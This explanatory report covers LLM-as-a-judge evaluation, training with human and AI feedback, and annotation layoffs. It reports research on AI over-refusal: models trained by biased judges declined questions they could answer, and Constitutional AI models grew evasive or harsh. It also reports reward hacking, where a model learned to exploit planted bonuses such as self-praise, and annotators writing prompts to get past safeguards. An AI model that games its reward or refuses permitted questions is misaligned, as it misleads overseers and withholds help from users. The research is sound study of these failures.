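Human labels are expensive, so an operator may want to reuse an old set. Prediction-powered inference can then give the wrong answer, because it assumes the human-labeled items resemble the items under test.

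Suppose an operator uses the judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones to rate a new system that is right half the time. The operator corrects the ratings with human labels from an older set in which 75% of the answers were good. The judge passes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of that set, so its average error there is zero. The plain version therefore subtracts nothing and reports 60% for the new system, instead of the true 50%. The tuned version reports 66%, which is even further off, because it relies more on the old human labels.

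The error-rate correction still gives 50%, because it never uses the share of good answers in the old set. Ignoring that share makes the correction imprecise on a random sample, but it prevents bias here. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of this kind of mismatch, only this correction remained unbiased out of four ways of using human labels.

That protection depends on the judge's pass rates being the same on the new answers, which is often doubtful. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passes far more of its own faulty code than of unrelated models' faulty code, so correcting its ratings with pass rates measured on other models' code would badly overrate its own code.

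A modest difference in the judge's pass rates can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system is right 45% of the time, and the judge still passes 90% of its correct answers but also passes 40% of its mistakes because they are more convincing. Its raw score is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4, or 62.5%. Using the first system's pass rates, the correction gives about 54%, so the second system appears to beat the first, which is right 50% of the time.

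*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the gap between the pass rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. One biology comparison that used a single human sample for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. On mathematics, the two gaps were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the corrected estimates were more reliable.

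The formula magnifies such mismatches because it divides by the gap between the pass rates. An unexpected 5-point change in the raw score becomes an error of about 8 points when the gap is 0.6, and 50 points when the gap is 0.1. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

Fiedler advises operators to measure the gap separately for each model and to share a human sample across models only if the gaps are similar. That check requires human labels for every model, which uses up much of the saving. Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for known causes such as answer length. The operator estimates pass rates separately for short and long answers, corrects each group, and averages the results. This requires enough human labels in every group.

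Public ranking sites have a related problem, because they don't choose comparisons at random. They may favour new models or pairs whose order is still uncertain. Even so, votes are scarce. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where the top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29 in October 2026.

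Sargent and colleagues' method combines a judge's predictions with human votes collected on a site, and gives more weight to votes on pairs that the site was unlikely to show. A vote on a pair with a 5% chance of appearing counts four times as much as one on a pair with a 20% chance. In tests on synthetic data, the method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision, partly because the site could show cheaper comparisons more often. They also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs.

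## Training experiments with human and model feedback

A formula can correct a judge's average score on a fixed set of answers. But training changes the model's answers to raise their ratings, so the model may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### Where the labels enter

Training with human preferences has three steps. Annotators read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, to predict those choices. The usual formula is

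P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. A lead of 1.10 means a 75% chance of being preferred. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

In training with AI feedback, a language model replaces the annotators in the first step, and the other two steps stay the same. A shorter version drops the reward model and has a language model judge score the new answers directly.

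### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced training with model feedback in place of human labels, but only for harmlessness. They still used 135,296 human comparisons of which answer was more helpful. A language model made all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, each guided by one of 16 written principles. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

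The researchers first gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model answered them, criticised its own answers under the principles and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers and used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

Annotators then talked with the finished models and chose between their replies, making about 18,000 comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

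This was not a clean test of AI labels against human ones, because the model trained with human labels had not learned from the rewritten answers first. The standard had also changed. The annotators who produced the older harmlessness labels had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the researchers told the final raters to prefer replies that explained an objection. The final raters therefore penalised evasiveness that the model had learned from the older labels. With written principles, a developer can change the standard without collecting new labels.

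Bai and colleagues also found that a model trained for too long became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

Google researchers ran the missing comparison. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, once with human labels and once with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Annotators rated the results:

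| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Annotators preferred the model trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length cut their win rates against the starting model to 61% and 59%, but the two still performed about equally.

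AI labels may have given better harmlessness results partly because the human labels were noisy. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier collection, and a reward model trained on them predicted only 72% of the human choices in a separate test set.

The AI labels worked as well as human labels, even though the reward model trained on them was less accurate at predicting human choices. On summaries, it predicted 74.2% of those choices, against 79.3% for the reward model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues also tried PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Its labels matched the annotators' choices on only 62.7% of pairs, but the model trained on them still beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with PaLM 2 L.

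Better labels can still improve the trained model. A more detailed prompt that asked for reasoning raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with annotators from 76.1% to 78.0%, and annotators preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time over those of the model trained on the simpler prompt's labels. This was only one pair of models, however, and the reward model behind the preferred summaries was the less accurate of the two at predicting human choices. A developer who compared the reward models on that accuracy would not have picked the better one.

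Mixing human and AI labels brought no benefit. A model trained on both beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

That experiment pooled AI and human labels without regard to which pairs were difficult. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves human labels for pairs that a model has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how closely the reward model's scores match the labels. It reverses labels that strongly conflict with the scores, and people label the next most doubtful pairs. Their labels and the most reliable AI labels are used to train a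 new reward model, and the process repeats.

On Anthropic's dialogues, accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labeled 7%. Over five rounds without any human labels, accuracy stayed near 75%.

They also trained models on each set of labels and measured how often the results beat a starting model:

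| Labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs people labelled clearly made the human labels more useful. The two-point lead over full human labelling is less convincing, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the winning responses and its preferences could account for a gap that small. The earlier experiments from Anthropic and Google are stronger evidence because people rated the final models.

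The accuracy figures in Xu and colleagues' study are also surprisingly high. In Google's experiment, reward models trained entirely on human labels from the same two sources reached only 72% to 79%. Xu and colleagues' human labels were probably more consistent, or their test pairs easier. A developer whose annotators often disagree would probably see a smaller gain.

Other researchers send the hard cases to a language model judge instead of to people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model trained on human preferences to score most answers, and a strong judge to score those where the reward model is uncertain. The right choice depends on whether people or the judge are better at the hard cases, which varies by task.

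### Rubric grading as a reward

A preference label records which answer was better but not why. In rubric training, the reward is the answer's rubric score. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines this score as the share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

When experts write the criteria, their decisions about what matters become part of the reward, and the judge can check far more answers than the experts could read. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a single training run for a small model used up to 30,720 judge calls. A rubric also lets the developer see which criteria the model keeps failing.

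*Autorubric* (2026) includes a small training trial with 402 prompts and about seven expert-checked criteria for each. Five passes through the training prompts cost about $12 in judge calls. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. A check with a second judge also suggested improvement but was inconclusive, so the evidence comes mainly from the judge that supplied the reward.

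Some rubrics involve much less expert work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, because human-written rubrics were scarce.

A judge can also apply good criteria badly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. If the judge is the model in training, it may also be too lenient on its own failures. Pombal and colleagues warn that such a model could learn to satisfy its own preferences without improving at the task.

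### Random errors and consistent ones

A poor labeller can train a good model because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, and a judge reverses a fifth of those labels at random. A still wins 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The reward model learns to score A above B by 0.62 log-odds instead of 1.10, so training is slower but still favours A.

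A consistent bias does not cancel. Suppose a judge chooses the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. By the reward formula, confidence is then worth 0.20. If training continues until it reaches the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty for changing, then

odds of a confident answer after training = odds before × e^(0.20/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.05 and confident wording in 10% of answers at the start, the share rises to 86%. Such a slight preference would barely lower the judge's agreement with people. Real training usually stops earlier, but it moves in the same direction.

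*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a 2023 study of reward models in which Leo Gao and colleagues found that the score used in training kept rising while true quality fell.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a rubric judge. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found one chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, certain words or a particular layout. The researchers tracked the original rubric score separately while they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model.

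The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Features that often appeared in good answers early in training spread soonest, in one case after 68 steps. Self-praise took more than 450 steps on both datasets. In the other two combinations, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, possibly because the feature was too rare in its answers.

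These are the scores of the models trained to follow instructions:

| Training | IFBench (checked by a program) | Arena-Hard (scored by a judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for a layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The self-praising model did worst on IFBench but best on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard differences are small and may be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge favored the habits the model had picked up. A developer who trains with one judge and evaluates with another that has similar preferences could miss the damage.

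The bonus was large, so the experiment cannot show how far a judge's ordinary biases would distort training.

### Twelve verdicts about capital cities

Yue and Vance studied biases that judges already had. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore scores higher on average only if the judge accepts the answer more than half the time. At the normal setting, a typical judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers also tested stricter settings.

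One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After a model trained with this grader, the grader accepted over 80% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, no more than chance. The model had memorised the grader's individual mistakes without learning a rule that applied to new questions.

The judges' mistakes did carry over to new questions when they affected a whole category. The judges tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered twelve such questions in the training set, and one judge, at its strictest setting, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama declined to answer 98% of 187 similar questions that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital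 for 94% of the questions it had declined.

The judges' strictness explains part of this loss. When random rejections made the model hold back equally often overall, it refused questions about 50% of these capitals. But in a milder setting, where the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two of the four judges still led Llama to refuse 38% and 42%, compared with 4% to 5% under random rejections.

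To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts at the milder setting and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. In a stricter version, rejecting only four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%. The reward helps explain this jump, because answering was worthwhile only if the grader accepted at least half of the answers. The training set had 17 questions of this kind, and if the grader also rejected the five that Llama got wrong, it accepted only 8 of the 17.

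The trained model also treated former and present-day states more differently than its judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained on its judgments refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges did not help because the judges shared this bias, and the refusal rate for former states was still at least 85%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, since the models refused fewer questions of other kinds.

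Replacing the judge with an answer key did not always prevent over-refusal. On one dataset, 37% to 39% of correct answers were marked wrong because they didn't match the key's short reference answers. These errors were spread across all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to decline 70% of new questions. Random errors are therefore more harmful when they are all in the same direction and the model has a safe alternative to answering.

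Yue and Vance recommend testing a judge on answers known to be correct before training begins, and counting its rejections separately for each kind of question. It is unclear how often the problem arises in longer, open-ended writing. They tried only one other task, which concerned refusals, and there the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories.

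## Case reports of lost annotation work

AI labels worked about as well as human ones in Google's experiment and cost far less, so developers have a clear reason to replace annotators. Since 2024, news organisations have reported several large cuts in annotation work, and some affected workers believe they trained the models that replaced them.

A layoff alone is weak evidence that a language model replaced the annotators. An annotation project can also end because the client has enough labels, wants to save money or has moved the work to another contractor. Showing that a model replaced the annotators requires evidence that the client still needs the same ratings and that a model now produces them. Annotators rarely have this evidence because they don't see what the client does after they leave. Their employer, usually a contractor, may not have it either.

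None of the six main cases meets that standard. The table puts those with the strongest evidence of replacement first.

| Case | Date | People | Stated reason | Evidence that models took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic's raters of Google's AI products | August 2025 | more than 200 | "ramp-down on the project" | Partly documented: GlobalLogic was reportedly training a system that could do the raters' work |
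| Covalen's staff in Dublin, mostly annotators for Meta | April 2026 | 720 at risk | "reduced demand and operational requirements" | Alleged by workers; Meta plans to use more AI in related work |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | September 2026 | unknown | "an assessment" | One of several likely causes |
| xAI's generalist tutors | September 2025 | at least 500 | a move to specialists | None direct |
| Appen's raters of Google search results | March 2024 | unknown | none reported | None direct |
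| Sama's staff in Nairobi, mostly on Meta projects | April 2026 | 1,108 | loss of Meta's contract | None |

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company, supplies Google with people who rate, rewrite and test the answers of its AI products. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises WIRED magazine's investigation of the layoffs. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, recruiting writers, teachers and others with advanced degrees. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them and found more through subcontractors. They worked on Google's Gemini models and on AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

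More than 200 raters lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and heard only that the project was ramping down. Internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could replace the raters.

Those documents are the most direct evidence in the six cases, because they concern a system meant to do the raters' own job. But a system in training may not have been good enough to use by August, and the documents don't show that it took over the ratings of the people who left. The cut was equal to only about a tenth of the 2,000 super raters, so many people were probably still doing this work afterwards.

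Many of the workers said instead that GlobalLogic had punished them for complaining about pay, job security and working conditions. The dispute began months before the layoffs. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), a team leader called Levario circulated a union survey about pay and benefits, and GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on workers' online social spaces the same month. A labour complaint followed, and at least two workers also filed complaints of retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases.

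Both explanations could be true. A company that expects to need fewer raters still has to choose whom to dismiss, and it might choose the ones who organise. Google's spokesperson said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions, but did not address either claim.

### Covalen's annotators in Dublin

Covalen is an Irish outsourcing firm that works mainly for Meta. In November 2025 it put 400 jobs at risk, more than 310 of them held by annotators, according to The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*. On 27 April 2026 it put another 720 at risk, including over 500 in annotation, The Journal reported. The rest were in content moderation, quality analysis and management.

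The annotators checked whether text and other material from Meta's AI models broke the company's rules on dangerous and illegal content. Some also wrote prompts to get past the models' safeguards, which could mean spending a day posing as a paedophile or as someone considering suicide. In WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’: Hundreds of Workers Training Meta’s AI Could Be Laid Off*, one employee described the job as "training the AI to take over our jobs", with each human decision an example for the AI to copy.

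Almost any annotator could make a similar claim, since most annotation helps train a model. The claim is stronger at Covalen because a model trained on thousands of decisions about whether content breaks the rules could learn to make those decisions itself. But the employee was describing the purpose of the work and had no way of knowing whether Meta had such a model ready.

Meta's statement comes close to confirming the claim. A spokesperson said that over the next few years Meta would use more advanced AI systems in "content enforcement and operations" and rely less on outside vendors. However, content enforcement mostly means finding and removing users' posts, which is the moderators' work, while about 70% of the jobs at risk in April were in annotation. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, also attributes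 the losses to Meta's plan to use fewer suppliers for content moderation. Neither source explains why Meta would need fewer people to check its AI models.

The Communications Workers' Union, which represents hundreds of Covalen's staff, offers another explanation, arguing that Meta is cutting its own staff and its vendor contracts to pay for AI. Meta had told its employees that a 10% cut in its workforce would help to offset its other investments, and it expected to spend up to $135 billion that year. If the union is right, the annotators lost their jobs because of Meta's spending on AI, whether or not a model took over their work.

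Poor work is unlikely to explain the job losses. Managers told staff in April that the decision was not related to performance, and one annotator who faced dismissal in November had heard two weeks earlier that the project was doing a great job.

About 400 of the 720 people had worked at Covalen for less than two years, too short a time to qualify for statutory redundancy pay, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike*. So Covalen had hired more than half of them since the spring of 2024, either to expand the work or to replace people who had left. The end of a temporary project would produce the same pattern as replacement by a model.

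Covalen's workers went on strike in January over the first round of cuts. After the second round, they held another one-day strike in May, and hundreds marched to Meta's European headquarters that month, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026). They wanted better severance and an end to a rule that bars them from applying to Meta's other vendors for six months. Eurofound lists the 700 job losses as planned and gives no end date.

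### Sama and the smart glasses

The largest cut with a known headcount is the one least related to automation. According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, Sama gave 1,108 workers in Nairobi six days' notice of redundancy on 16 April 2026, and most of them worked on a contract that Meta had ended.

Some of the work was labelling images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the camera recorded. In February, workers told two Swedish newspapers that the footage included people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Sama the next month and then ended it, saying that Sama did not meet its standards.

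Sama said it had received no notice of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers for speaking out. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* notes that Meta had not responded to that allegation and would not specify which standards Sama had breached.

The timing makes a connection with the newspaper reports likely. Meta may have wanted to punish the workers, or to distance itself from a contractor at the centre of a privacy scandal. It could have had either motive without having a model that could label the footage. Meta may still need people for this work and may have moved it to another contractor.

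In April, Sama said it would continue its main business of data annotation and model evaluation. By November, the company was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported by Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Moderators who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama between 2019 and 2023 had sued both Sama and Meta over the psychological harm the work caused. Eight days after the news of the liquidation, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported a new call for compensation from the Oversight Lab, a human rights group that had advised the workers dismissed in April. The group objects that workers have to pursue the contractor while the company that benefited from their work stands aside.

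A dispute in Spain followed a similar course, although it concerns moderators, not annotators. Telus, a Canadian contractor, cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract there. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a small union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over unequal pay. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the decision was economic. Meta's contractors in Barcelona, Dublin and Nairobi announced almost 4,000 job cuts in total in 2025 and April 2026, not counting Covalen's first round. The cuts fit Meta's stated plan to rely less on vendors, but the plan doesn't show how much of the work went to models.

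### Appen and xAI

Google's $83 million contract with Appen, an annotation company, ended in March 2024. Appen's raters judged how relevant and trustworthy search results were. Shortly before the contract ended, Chang wrote on the labour law site OnLabor that it was unclear "what or who" would replace them.

When the contract ended, Google was still paying people to do related work. It had begun building the team of super raters at GlobalLogic the year before, and some of them went on to rate AI Overviews, the summaries on its search page. Rating an AI summary is a different task from rating a list of links, so the old work did not simply move to GlobalLogic.

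On 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI emailed at least 500 members of its annotation team, its largest team, to say that it was reducing its number of generalist tutors, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). These tutors sorted and explained raw data to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI said at the time that it was hiring in many fields and would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

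xAI may have needed generalist annotators less because Grok or another model could already label ordinary material well enough, leaving people only the subjects it couldn't handle. The company might equally have decided that expert data would improve Grok more, regardless of who labelled the easy material. It gave no figures that would show which explanation is right.

The specialists may not have fully replaced the generalists, either. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, an article on an investor site, that xAI had paused hiring specialist tutors. xAI gave no reason, and Miller's suggestion that regulators' concerns played a part is speculation.

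### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, its online marketplace for small tasks, in stages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, it stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and planned no new features, but let existing customers continue. Less than four weeks later, it announced that the whole site would close on 30 September.

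The only reason Amazon gave was that the decision followed "an assessment". Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) covers payments and refunds but gives no further explanation. It also states that customers of two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, can no longer use Mechanical Turk workers to label data or check a model's output.

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people lost work. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the figure of 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's product documentation and is not a recent count. Some people still relied on Mechanical Turk for a living. Kauffman began working there in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and it became her full-time job.

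Competition and neglect are the best-supported explanations for MTurk's closure. Krista Pawloski, who started on the site in 2008 and later helped lead the workers' organisation Turkopticon, describes both in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. She writes that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years" while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took its business. Pawloski is a critic of Amazon, but she saw the decline from the inside for many years. The site's copyright notice still ended in 2018 when Amazon announced the closure, which is a small piece of evidence for the neglect she describes.

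Fraud is a weaker explanation because it can't by itself account for Mechanical Turk closing while Prolific grew. The best-known problem was that workers secretly used language models for tasks meant for people, which The Decoder argues undermined Mechanical Turk's value as a source of human data. This may have driven some customers away, but the researchers who detected it there in 2023 also found it on Prolific, one of the sites that gained from Mechanical Turk's decline.

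Automation probably played some part. After Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the site's workers, a customer with simple texts to label had little reason to keep paying people. TechSpot (2026) also mentions AI-based platforms among the rivals the site was losing ground to.

However, some of the work was never suitable for a model, because researchers used the site to survey people and wanted the views of real respondents. Some demand for human data work also remained when Amazon announced the closure. Pawloski said that insurance and travel companies were hurrying to find another platform, which they would not have needed if models could already handle their tasks.

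The effects of competition and automation are also hard to separate. Developers now tend to use specialist vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI, whose experts can handle difficult cases. One likely reason is that models have become good enough at easy labels that only the hard ones are worth paying people for. In that case, Mechanical Turk lost simple tasks to models while difficult ones went to its rivals. A count of its tasks by type over the last few years could test this, but Amazon has not published one.

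### Why these cases can't give a rate

The four cases with a headcount add up to about 2,500 people, or about 2,800 with Covalen's first round. This total includes moderators and managers, and most of the people counted worked for companies where nobody has produced direct evidence of replacement, so it can't be used as a minimum number of annotators replaced by models. Announcements can also overstate the losses. Covalen put 400 jobs at risk in November 2025, but the redundancies came to about 300.

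The rate of displacement is the number of annotators replaced in a year divided by the number working, and the two numbers are equally uncertain. Half a million people once signed up for Mechanical Turk, but that total includes abandoned accounts, so it doesn't show how many people were working as annotators.

News reports also miss jobs that disappear when a company stops hiring, because reporters have no dismissed workers to interview. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 annotators and 5% of them leave each month. If it stops replacing them, it will have about 540 after a year (1,000 × 0.95<sup>12</sup>), a loss of about 460 positions without any dismissals. That is more than twice as many as GlobalLogic cut. Similarly, if xAI's planned expansion stalled, hundreds of specialist jobs may never have been created.

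The cases that become public are also unusual because formal layoffs are easier to document than lost freelance work. Irish law requires at least 30 days of consultation before a large layoff, and Kenyan law requires employers to notify workers and the authorities. Both rules create documents and dates that reporters can use. A freelancer on an annotation site gets no such notice and may just find that there are no more tasks. Eurofound's database has similar limits because it covers only large restructurings reported in the main national media or on company websites.

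Labour disputes also attract attention. Before the cuts described here, Appen's raters had protested over pay in 2023, GlobalLogic's had tried to unionise, Covalen's had gone on strike and Sama's had spoken to the press, so reporters and unions were already following these workers. The replacement of annotators who had never complained would be less likely to make the news. The reported cases may therefore also make retaliation seem more common among annotation layoffs than it is.

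Reports of layoffs can overstate the overall loss of annotation work as well as understate it. When a client moves a contract, the news covers the old contractor's layoffs but usually not the new contractor's hiring. A thousand people could lose their jobs in one city while another thousand find the same work elsewhere, with no change in the total.

The clients could settle much of this from their own records. For any one task, Google or Meta could compare the number of ratings from people and from models before and after a cut. If the total stayed the same while the models' share rose, that would be good evidence of replacement. If the number of ratings from both people and models fell, the project had probably ended.

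## Market data and worker surveys on pay and hiring

Vendors' revenue and pay rates cover more of the market than reports of layoffs, which can't show whether developers are buying more or less human judgement overall. Surveys record annotators' own accounts of their work. The vendor data and the surveys both leave large gaps.

### Three effects on human hours

Using a language model judge for routine ratings cuts the hours that people work. It also makes evaluation much cheaper, so a developer may evaluate far more answers than before. It creates new tasks for people too, such as writing criteria, checking the judge's verdicts and labelling cases where its verdicts are doubtful.

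Suppose a developer pays annotators to rate 10,000 answers a month. At six minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. The developer then switches to a language model judge and sends only the hardest 1% of answers to people, who spend 15 minutes on each. The table shows the monthly human hours if the number of answers stays at 10,000 or rises to 200,000.

| Human work per month | Before the judge | Judge, 10,000 answers | Judge, 200,000 answers |
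|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ratings | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cases | counted above | 25 | 500 |
| Writing criteria | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Checking the judge on 1,000 answers | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total hours | 1,000 | 325 | 800 |

With the same number of answers, human hours fall by two-thirds. Rating 20 times as many answers brings back 475 hours, but the total is still a fifth lower than before. In general,

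human hours = F + V × s × t

where F is the time spent on criteria and checking, V is the number of answers, s is the share sent to people and t is the time each of those takes.

In this example, hours return to 1,000 only when the developer rates 28 times as many answers as before. If the judge improves and people see 0.5% of answers, the developer has to rate 56 times as many. If people see 6%, the share that people labelled on Anthropic's dialogues in the *RLTHF* training experiment, rating less than five times as many answers is enough.

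F doesn't have to grow much with volume, because the precision of a corrected score depends mainly on the number of human labels. A developer who rates 20 times as many answers doesn't need 20 times as many human labels. Writing the criteria takes much longer if every question has its own list, as in HealthBench.

Spending on annotation can rise while hours fall. If a company replaces 1,000 hours of work a month at $15 an hour with 800 hours at $60, its monthly bill rises from $15,000 to $48,000. A data vendor's growing revenue is therefore weak evidence that annotators are working more hours. The new work may also require a specialist such as a lawyer, who is unlikely to be the person who lost the old hours.

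The new tasks may not last either. The journalist Josh Dzieza, quoted in Longreads, says the number of people doing data work may keep rising, but he expects each gig to last only until machines can do it.

### Autor and Thompson on expertise

The effect on pay depends on which tasks machines take over. Autor and Thompson (2025) model this effect in *Expertise* with two main assumptions. The first is that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, but none above it. The second is that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over.

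If a machine does the simpler tasks in a job, workers spend more of their time on the difficult ones. Fewer people qualify for the work, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. If the machine does the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. To measure expertise, they used the vocabulary of each description, since expert tasks tend to involve rare words that belong to one field. Two kinds of clerk illustrate the result:

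| Occupation | Tasks that computers mainly took | Workers, 1980 to 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Simpler ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Expert ones, such as checking stock against price rules | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

The pattern held across occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations tending to grow when they gained tasks and shrink when they lost them.

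Employment of accounting clerks could also have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this explanation but exclude it from their model by assuming that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more that their total spending on it rises. Whether developers spend more on evaluation when it gets cheaper depends on how far V grows in the example above.

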